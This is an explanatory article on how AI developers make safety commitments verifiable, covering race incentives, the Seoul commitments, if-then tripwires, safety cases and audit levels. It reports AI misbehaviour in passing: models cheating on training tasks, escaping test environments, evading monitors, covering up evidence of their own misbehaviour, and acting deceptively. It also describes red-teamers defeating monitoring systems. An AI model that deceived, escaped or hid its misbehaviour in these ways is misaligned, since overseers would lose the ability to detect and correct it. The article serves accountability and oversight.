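# Verifiable claims and trust between AI developers: how commitments are made checkable, and how civil society and regulators demand it

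## Why AI developers cannot simply take each other's word

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a verifiable claim is a statement about an AI system or a company's conduct that is precise enough for an outsider with stated evidence to find it false. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, promise to test their models, secure them and, if necessary, delay them. Verifiable claims are meant to address the problem that outsiders, including rival developers, often cannot tell whether a developer keeps such promises. A company that suspects its rivals of neglecting such promises has a reason to do the same.

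The problem came into public view in September 2026, when the heads of the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said that AI development needs to slow down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but competition has driven part of the technology's progress, so the industry's proposals depend on collaboration between companies and, to an extent, on government regulation. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) names distrust as the critical barrier, since few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it.

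### The parties and the terms

A check involves a developer who makes a claim, a verifier who examines the evidence for it, and an audience who relies on the result. The verifier may be a regulator or an outside assessor that the developer neither owns nor governs. The audience may be rivals, customers, governments or the public, and their needs differ. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives examples. A user may want to know how well a translation service protects sensitive documents. A regulator may need to trace the steps that led to an autonomous vehicle's accident. A developer may want to know whether its competitors will follow best practice or cut corners to gain an advantage.

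Brundage and colleagues use "trust" narrowly, to mean that one party gains confidence in the reliability of another's claims because of evidence about those claims or related ones. In their example, passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions that surround aviation safety, not because of its publicity campaigns.

A commitment is a public promise about future conduct. For example, in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the company would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such a promise can't be found true or false on the day it is made, but it becomes checkable once it yields verifiable claims. A hypothetical example is "An outside team has held working badges and company laptops at our main office since 1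 November", because the badge records or the team itself could show it to be false.

Many statements by developers are too vague to verify. One sample claim in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* is a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests", which is too broad for any single body of evidence to settle. A promise to follow a specified protocol for handling data is much easier to test. Evidence can make a verifiable claim more or less likely without proving it, and how much certainty a verifier can reach varies from claim to claim.

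### Why competition erodes care

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explained in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why rival developers need verifiable evidence about one another. They began with what responsible development requires, which is testing a system's safety and security, studying its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon it. This takes money and time, and delay hurts a developer if the first company to market gains customers, data and staff that latecomers cannot easily win back.

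Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argued that this is most plausibly because market forces, liability law and regulation make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They expected all three to work less well for AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and its own developer may struggle to measure it. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

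Under those conditions, a race can escalate. One company spends less on safety to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their spending too. The companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is better off not cooperating. Some such problems, such as price wars, are good for the public, and competition law exists partly to keep companies from solving those. Cooperation here means only that the companies maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety while they compete over everything else.

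The argument assumes that moving first is an advantage, which may be wrong. Askell and colleagues acknowledged research suggesting that latecomers often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' spending and mistakes. If that holds for AI, speed is worth less and the pressure to cut corners weakens. Askell and colleagues also assumed that companies care only about profit, which they did not believe, to examine a worst case.

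They then identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, illustrated several of them with examples from other industries.

- High trust: each company is confident that the others will take care as well.
- Shared upside: companies gain a lot when all of them take care.
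- Low exposure: a careful company loses little if a rival turns out to be careless. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, a manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that did not, because the other could not sell there.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by being careless while others are careful. A maker of USB connectors that ignores the standard ends up with a product that fits almost nothing.
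- Shared downside: everyone suffers if everyone is careless. After the Three Mile Island accident the American nuclear industry created and funded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

Trust concerns what a company believes about its rivals, while the other four factors concern what each outcome is worth to the company. They affect one another. If the rewards for care go up, a rival is more likely to be careful, so the company has more reason to trust it.

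### A two-company example

Suppose Company A and Company B are building similar systems, and each must either take care or rush. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best when both are careful. But A has to choose without knowing what B will do. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B is careful. Then:

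- if A is careful, it can expect 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is 4*p*;
- if A rushes, it can expect 3 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*.

Being careful is at least as good for a company as rushing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least 2/3. If *p* is lower, the company does better by rushing, even if it would much prefer a careful industry.

Evidence about B can therefore change what A does, even if A's own costs and values stay the same. If A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B will take care, taking care is worth 2 to A and rushing is worth 2.5, so A rushes. If an outside assessor's findings raise A's estimate to 80 per cent, taking care is worth 3.2 and rushing is worth 2.8, so A takes care.

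A bare promise from B would not have the same effect. Suppose B has already decided to rush. It earns 3 if A is careful and 2 if A rushes, so it benefits if A believes it will be careful. A careful B also benefits from that belief, because it earns 4 if A is careful and nothing if A rushes. Both kinds of company would make the same promise, so A learns very little from it. Evidence would help A if a careful company could produce it and a careless one could not, or could do so only at great expense.

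The other four factors lower the level of trust that A needs. The threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2 if mutual care pays 5 instead of 4, if a careful company facing a rusher gets 1 instead of 0, if the lone rusher gets 2 instead of 3, or if mutual rushing pays 1 instead of 2. The four effects are equal only because of the numbers chosen here. A programme of outside checks therefore needs stronger evidence when the incentives are less favourable to care.

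More information about a rival can sometimes increase the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in which the winner takes nearly everything. Effective verification can calm the early part of the race, but near the end, a company or country that learns its rival is about to deploy may release an unsafe system first to avoid total defeat. The paper proposes pairing verification with an arrangement for sharing the prize. It therefore matters whether a check shows how careful a rival is or how close it is to finishing, though a single inspection may well show both.

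### When rushing pays whatever the rival does

The incentives change if the company that rushes alone against a careful rival earns 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first powerful system captures most of the market. If B is careful, A gets 5 by rushing and 4 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 0 by taking care. Rushing is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both rush and earn 2 each when they could have earned 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A would rush even if it were certain that B would be careful.

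The prospect of being caught can change A's choice. If a check detects rushing with probability *q*, and the penalty is *F* in the same units as the payoffs, then against a careful rival rushing is worth 5 − *q* × *F* and care is worth 4. Care is at least as good when *q* × *F* is at least 1. The penalty must therefore be at least 10 if checks catch one rusher in ten, but only 2 if they catch one in two. Better detection can replace harsher punishment, which is useful when no one has the power to punish harshly. The penalty might be a fine set by law, the loss of customers, or a rival's withdrawal of its matching pledge.

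If A is penalized for rushing whatever B does, A has reason to be careful only if *p*, its estimate of the chance that B is careful, is at least 2 minus the expected penalty. An expected penalty of 1 is therefore just enough, and only if A is certain that B is careful. At 1.5, A must think the chance is at least one half. At 2, care is no worse for A than rushing, even if B rushes. Between 1 and 2, A needs both a credible threat that its own rushing will be detected and credible evidence that B will be careful.

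Researchers disagree about which set of payoffs is closer to reality, and most of the formal work concerns states rather than companies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) supports the pessimistic version. In its model, each of two economies values its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so either one loses relative security if it pauses alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues instead that a race between states to build superintelligence is better seen as a trust dilemma, as in the first table, where cooperation is the sound choice for a state that expects its rival to cooperate. This is because mutual racing would be so bad for both states, given the dangers of war, of losing control of the system and of concentrated power.

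Much of this disagreement depends on how likely the players think a shared disaster is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculated that a perceived 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough to hold two states to an agreement. That result assumes that they value winning only moderately more than the existing balance of power, and that the first to defect has no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe play brings a higher payoff in every round, and two unsafe players do better per round than two safe ones. Over the whole race, two safe players do better only if the maximum accumulated risk of ruin exceeds about 13 per cent. Two companies that accept the same facts could therefore see different incentives if one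 looks a single product cycle ahead and the other looks ten years ahead.

Neither these percentages nor the thresholds of 2/3 and 1 are estimates of what real developers face. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also uses payoff tables, advises readers to focus on the ranking of the outcomes and put little weight on the specific numbers. The ranking is enough to show what a check has to do. If a developer's payoff from rushing alone is lower than from mutual care, evidence about the rival may suffice. If it is higher, someone must also be able to detect and penalize the developer that rushes.

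Askell and colleagues pointed out that a single-round example probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. Companies that meet repeatedly can build trust early and retaliate later, and the fear of retaliation works like a penalty, but only if the rival notices the breach. Very rapid progress would also weaken this fear, since a company that pulls far enough ahead need not worry about the next round. The model also assumes that each company understands perfectly what the other is doing. In practice, it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, which leaves its rivals with no clear breach to respond to.

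### What Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which Miles Brundage published with 58 co-authors in April 2020, was the fullest early attempt to supply the missing evidence. It grew out of a workshop in San Francisco a year earlier. Its authors came from companies, universities and research institutes, and included the three people who wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation.

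Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations and sorted the possible tools, which they called mechanisms, into three kinds. Institutional mechanisms shape the incentives of the people who develop AI and make their behaviour more visible. Software mechanisms provide evidence about particular AI systems. Hardware mechanisms concern the physical computers and can support claims about security or how a company uses its computing power.

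| Kind | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | A coalition of interested parties | Set up a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits |
| Institutional | Organisations developing AI | Run red-team exercises, in which people probe a system for ways to misuse or break it, and share methods |
| Institutional | AI developers | Try out bounties, or rewards for people who report bias and safety flaws |
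| Institutional | AI developers | Share more information about AI incidents |
| Software | Standards bodies, with academia and industry | Develop requirements for audit trails, the records of how a safety-critical system was developed and used |
| Software | AI organisations and funders | Support research into interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, with a focus on risk assessment and auditing |
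| Software | AI developers | Build, share and use tools that protect personal data in machine learning, and measure them against common standards |
| Hardware | Industry and academia | Develop security features for AI chips, or agree on best practice for secure hardware |
| Hardware | One or more AI developers | Account in detail for the computing power that one project uses, and report whether others could do the same |
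| Hardware | Government funders | Give academic researchers much more computing power, so that they can verify companies' claims |

Several of these proposals would raise the chance of catching a dishonest developer. An auditor with precise computing records, for instance, might notice that a company has more computing power available than it reported using on a project, and so uncover undisclosed work. Academics with enough computing power could repeat a company's experiment to check the result. Other proposals mainly help an honest developer show that it is honest. Secure hardware, for example, can support a claim that customers' data stayed private even from someone who had broken into the rest of the machine.

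The list of recommendations in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* contains no penalties, and half of them ask only developers to act. They address trust and detection but leave the consequences of being caught to others. The paper concludes that a claim may be shown to be false without anything happening, because the people harmed lack the power to force a correction, and that regulation will be needed. It also notes that narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones the public cares about most. A model's score on one safety test, for example, is far easier to establish than its safety in general. The paper adds that a method for checking a claim may exist without anyone using it. Developers have since taken up outside scrutiny, at least in part. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting independent evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according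 to the Los Angeles Times.

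## Writing a safety commitment that outsiders can check

Whether outsiders can catch a developer breaking a promise depends first on how the developer worded it. A company that writes "We test our models thoroughly before release" could spend an afternoon on the tests or a year, and call either one thorough. No evidence could show the sentence to be false. A developer that wants to make a checkable commitment has to answer eight questions:

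- Who is making the promise?
- Which models does it cover?
- What must the company do, and at what threshold?
- By when must it act?
- What evidence will it produce?
- Who may see that evidence?
- What happens if the company breaks the promise?
- How may the company change the text?

A safety commitment defines a breach by stating who must do what, for which models, and by when. Evidence and access let someone notice a breach. The consequences of a breach and the rules for changing the commitment matter most when the company would rather not keep it.

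### Rewriting a vague promise

A hypothetical developer, Example AI, could fix the sentence by adding one answer at a time. Each addition makes a breach easier to show but has some downside for the company.

| Question | Words that Example AI adds | Cost to Example AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | "Example AI Ltd and every company it controls ..." | It can't release an untested model through a subsidiary. |
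| Which models? | "... will test every new or updated model that it offers to customers or gives its own staff for daily work ..." | Small updates and internal tools need testing too. |
| What act and threshold? | "... on the hacking tasks in Annex A, and will not release a model that completes more than 20 per cent of them." | It may have to hold back a model that would sell well. |
| By when? | "It will finish the tests at least 14 days before release." | A rival may launch first. |
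| What evidence? | "It will keep a log of every test run that nobody can alter, and write a dated report of the scores." | It pays for staff and storage, and creates records that a court could order it to hand over. |
| Who may see it? | "An outside assessor may read the log. The public will get the report on the day of release." | Rivals learn something about the model, and a stranger sees confidential systems. |
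| What follows a breach? | "If it breaks these rules, it will announce the breach and withdraw the model within 48 hours." | It loses sales and lets customers down. |
| How may the text change? | "A change that weakens these rules takes effect 90 days after publication." | It is stuck for three months with a rule that turns out to be useless. |

Suppose Example AI starts selling a model on 20 March, and its report shows that testing ended on 12 March. The company has broken its promise, and a customer who knows nothing about AI can prove it. Finding other breaches would require an assessor. If the company ran the tests five times and reported only the most favourable run, the report would look fine, but the other four runs would be in the log.

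A company that releases six models a year, one after another, would lose 84 days to the waiting period alone unless it could use the time for other work.

A precise promise can still be weak. Example AI could fill Annex A with tasks that no current model can complete, and it would never have to hold anything back. If it publishes the tasks, outsiders can point out that they are too hard to be a useful warning, but the company or its rivals could then train models on them. Showing the tasks only to the assessor avoids this, but everyone else then has to trust the assessor's judgement.

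OpenAI adopted an internal rule with several of these parts in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule applies to evaluations that involve tools and to reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), for every model at least as capable as one called Sol. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

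An outsider would need the alarm records to tell whether staff paused in time, and OpenAI's own measurements to tell which models are as capable as Sol. A developer can avoid the second problem by using someone else's definition of which models a commitment covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers models that meet the definitions in California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act.

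### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made the promises listed in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) reprints clauses II to IV, which concern severe risks.

Under clause II, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The clause does not specify who decides what is intolerable. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but a company could still set its thresholds very high. Other parts of the clause are easier to check. A company must explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk, so anyone can read its published framework and see whether it does both.

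Clause III requires each company to explain how it will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds. The strongest promise is in Clause IV, where companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no such measures would be enough. But the same clause lets companies proceed if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold. An outsider who measures a risk above the threshold has therefore shown only that they disagree with the company's assessment. To prove a breach, they would need internal records showing that the company thought the risk was too high and proceeded anyway.

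The companies also said they intended to have their frameworks ready by the AI Action Summit in France in 2025. This was the easiest part to check, because it had a date and a public result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025, by which time twenty had signed the commitments.

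A promise is also easier to check if keeping it involves an outsider. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The institute could tell whether it had access without inspecting the companies' records.

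### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to study how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means computing power. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never learned how the company would calculate that figure.

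One of Kahn's sources described several possible readings. The team might get 20 per cent of the compute in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If the compute secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, the team would receive 80 units in total under the first reading and 20 under the second. Under the third, nobody could show that OpenAI had fallen short until the fourth year, which began in July 2026.

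OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent of the compute secured by July 2023. Instead it got a much smaller share of a budget that the company reviewed every quarter, and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

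The sources agree on the main point, although one disagreed with the others about when the trouble began. But they spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, so the public had to rely on leaks to judge a promise about a quantity the company could have measured and published.

OpenAI could have written: "In each year to July 2027, the Superalignment team will receive at least 20 per cent of the chip-hours available from the chips we had secured by 1 July 2023. An outside accountant will confirm the figure every July." A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. This version would have specified how to calculate the share and produced a first result in July 2024. It would also have limited OpenAI's freedom to move chips to its products when demand rose.

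### If-then commitments

OpenAI's pledge applied from the day it was made, but many safety promises concern models that do not exist yet. Developers usually write these promises as if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay the model until they are ready. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls the capability a tripwire.

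His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests imagining someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If it can't do both, it should not release or even store the model.

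Nobody can test this tripwire directly, because the test would involve making real weapons. Karnofsky described several substitutes. Researchers could ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless agent. They could have a human expert play a future model, to find out which steps are hardest and turn them into quick tests. Most commonly, they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is unlikely to manage the real task, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. A cautious company therefore acts when the easier tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

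OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition shows how bad an outcome the company has in mind, but nobody can measure the harm before it happens. Outsiders need a trigger they can check earlier, such as the score on a test that stands in for the harm, so the company also has to publish that test and the score that would make it act.

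The "then" half can be vague too. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, named dangerous capability levels but let the company decide case by case which safeguards each one required. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause "or implement additional protocols". Since it could do either, an outsider could not have proved a breach just by showing that it had not paused.

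Even a numerical trigger may be impossible to check from outside. In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

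### The case for promises that can change

Karnofsky thinks developers should publish if-then commitments early and revise them often, even if the first versions are vague. In *Developing AI Risk Management* (2024), he argues that the strongest evidence about dangerous AI systems may not exist until the systems do, and that other industries took decades to develop mature risk management. He compares early commitments to a "minimum viable product", a basic version that a technology company releases to learn from how people use it. He expects that if companies waited for rigorous commitments, most would do very little in the meantime.

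The conditional form also helps people who disagree about the future agree on a rule. Someone who expects dangerous models next year would expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks they will never arrive would expect the company to pay for little more than tests. Karnofsky hoped practices tested this way would become industry standards and then law. He did not think voluntary promises alone would keep risks low.

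Karnofsky suggested that critics should pay less attention to a lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the questions they left open. By that standard the early record was poor, since he noted in the same article for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) that companies had published few updates so far. He is married to the president of Anthropic and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her, so he is not a neutral judge of how patient critics should be with the companies.

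One objection is that a promise doesn't bind a developer who can rewrite it. Developers are most tempted to do so just when keeping the promise would start to require sacrifices. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI began to rewrite its safety framework that August, while one of its models was approaching the framework's highest level for hacking ability. OpenAI was tightening its controls at the time, so a late revision doesn't always weaken a commitment. But a rival has little reason to rely on a text that it knows may change at the critical moment.

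*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes the same objection by imagining a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. According to the essay, models have since done these things or come close, and companies should pause as they would have promised then. Karnofsky could reply that a rule written in 2020 may have picked the wrong warning signs, which is why he wants revision. Triggers have also had some effect. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 after both a security incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the top hacking threshold in its framework.

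A company can include what Karnofsky calls an escape clause, which says it may stop following its commitments if a rival that ignores them is close to building a more capable model. This protects a careful company from being overtaken, and it is more honest than quietly amending the commitments later. But if the company alone decides what "close" means, it can drop its commitments whenever it likes. A checkable version would name an outsider to judge the evidence about the rival.

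Three other remedies make it harder to rewrite a promise at the critical moment.

**Notice periods.** A company can promise to wait a fixed period before weakening its safety rules, while applying stricter ones at once. The delay must be longer than the usual gap between a worrying test result and the planned release. Otherwise the company could see the result, change the rule and still launch on time. It could also promise to keep each model under the rules that applied when its training began.

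**Change logs.** A change log shows each old version of a commitment beside the new one, ideally with the reason for the change. Outsiders can keep one without the company's help. ConductAtlas (2026), for example, recorded a change to the web page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* between 4 and 5 September 2026. It stored each version with a time and a hash, a short code calculated from the text that would almost certainly differ if anyone altered a word. Only the page's formatting had changed. Such a log can reveal an unannounced edit to a public commitment, but it can't show whether the company has changed what it does.

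Someone outside the company can hold a veto over changes to a safety commitment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists OpenAI's own head of safety systems, chief information security officer and general counsel among those who can propose updates to that framework. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, however, obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. OpenAI can't revise these promises as freely as its own policy because they appear in a memorandum with one state and a formal statement from the other. But approval takes time, and officials may not know enough to judge a technical change, so outside approval suits broad duties better than test scores that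 need frequent updates.

### Safety cases

Companies also make claims that are too broad for any single test, such as "this model is safe to train". A safety case breaks such a claim into smaller ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them.

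*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four categories of safety argument, the simplest of which is that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. As models become more capable, developers find this harder to claim and have to argue instead that their safeguards are strong enough.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before they start or continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, lists the three technical layers that the documents should cover. The table turns each layer into a claim and adds an example of a finding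 that would count against it.

| Smaller claim | Evidence or safeguard that OpenAI proposes | A finding that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward the model for misbehaving | Automated and human review of training data, and repair of tasks on which the model can cheat | A task on which the model earned high marks by cheating |
| The model cannot get out of its test environment | Repeated attempts to break out, and fixes for any gaps | A route to the internet that the testers missed |
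| Monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour in time | Monitors tuned to miss very little, deadlines for answering alarms, and an automatic pause if nobody answers | A planted violation that set off no alarm, or a run that continued after an unanswered one |

A critic can now reopen the argument by showing that one claim fails, without having to prove that the whole system is dangerous. OpenAI also wants developers to keep tamper-proof records of what their AI agents do, so that after an incident, investigators can trace what happened.

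The argument that connects the claims also needs checking. Suppose that training fails to prevent a dangerous action in 1 case in 10, that the test environment fails to contain 1 in 10 of those, and that monitors miss 1 in 10 of the remainder. If the failures are independent, 1 case in 1,000 gets past all three safeguards. But a model clever enough to break out may also be good at avoiding notice. If monitors miss half of the breakouts, 1 case in 200 gets through, even though the first two safeguards work as well as before. These numbers are illustrative, but researchers at Anthropic have written that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and any such limit depends on similar assumptions about failure rates and independence.

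Under OpenAI's proposal, a member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, including its assumptions, and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause the affected runs. *Safety Cases Explained* contrasts safety cases with the usual practice, in which a company runs some tests but can release the model whatever the results.

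The proposal does not fully answer the eight questions. It covers reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside or outside the company, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Developers should limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, but outsiders could check this only if developers published the numbers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure that the measures would be enough, but thought that full adoption would put the industry far ahead of its current practice.

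OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had begun using safety cases by November 2026. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Outsiders would still see only part of the evidence. In 卜's account of the September proposal, internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to test whether it is sound. The public receives the findings of investigations into serious incidents after those investigations end. A rival that wants to know whether a run is safe before it starts would have to rely on what the auditors can see and are free to report.

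## Deciding what evidence a claim needs

The evidence a claim needs depends on what the claim is about and how much dishonesty the check has to withstand. A customer who wants to know whether a model refuses to write malicious software can ask it to write some. A rival that wants to know whether a company is secretly training a larger model would need records of how the company uses its chips, and a reason to believe the records are complete, because questioning the public model wouldn't reveal the training.

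### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The table starts with the evidence that is easiest to fake. The order is only rough, because each kind of evidence suits different claims. For example, no test of the model would reveal that engineers felt pressure to skip a test, but an interview might.

| Evidence | Claims it can support | How a developer could mislead the verifier |
|---|---|---|
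| Self-report | That the developer has committed itself to one version of events, which others can later compare with the facts | State something false, or leave out the bad results |
| Documents, such as policies, test reports and safety cases | That the company has a procedure, and that its reasoning holds together | Write a procedure that staff ignore, or withhold a document that contradicts it |
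| Tests through the public interface | That the released model has a certain ability, or responds in a certain way to particular requests | Train the model on the test questions, or give the tester's account stricter safeguards |
| Tests with internal access | What the model could do if its safeguards failed, and some of how it reaches its answers | Supply a weaker version of the model |
| Records of training and internal use | How much computing power the company used and for what, and whether it followed its own release rules | Leave some chips out of the records, or edit the logs |
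| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written rules in practice | Choose who speaks, coach them, or make them afraid to be frank |
| Continuous monitoring | That a safeguard stayed on, and that nothing important has changed since the last assessment | Route activity around the monitor, or tamper with it |

An assessor gains confidence by comparing several kinds of evidence, since a dishonest developer has to keep its story consistent across all of them. If Example AI's documents mention only one large training run, but its computing records leave the use of 40 per cent of its chips unexplained, the assessor can ask the staff what those chips were used for.

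Documents are often enough to show that an argument is weak. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, and it gave METR non-public material to help check the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, a finding that did not require METR to show that the risk was high.

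It is harder to establish from documents that a conclusion is right. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is useful, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

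Internal access lets assessors examine models that the public can't use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

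Assessors also need to test the monitoring. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and the research group Redwood Research also found several in a similar exercise at OpenAI. The threat may come from the monitored model rather than the company. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommended protecting logs and monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

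Sound evidence about one part of a company can mislead if it is treated as evidence about the whole. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor may correctly find that a company's flagship product is well controlled, but miss an internal tool with much wider permissions. Or the public interface may be secure while the company stores the model's weights on a poorly protected server. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its public safeguards.

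### How much deception a check can withstand

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, its chains of thought, and a little internal information | Most of what the company states about itself is true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
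| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of computing and decisions, and interviews | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, the training data, all relevant staff, and continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
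| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of chips, surprise visits, and several independent teams | Nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers of the checks failed to foresee | Several million dollars a year |

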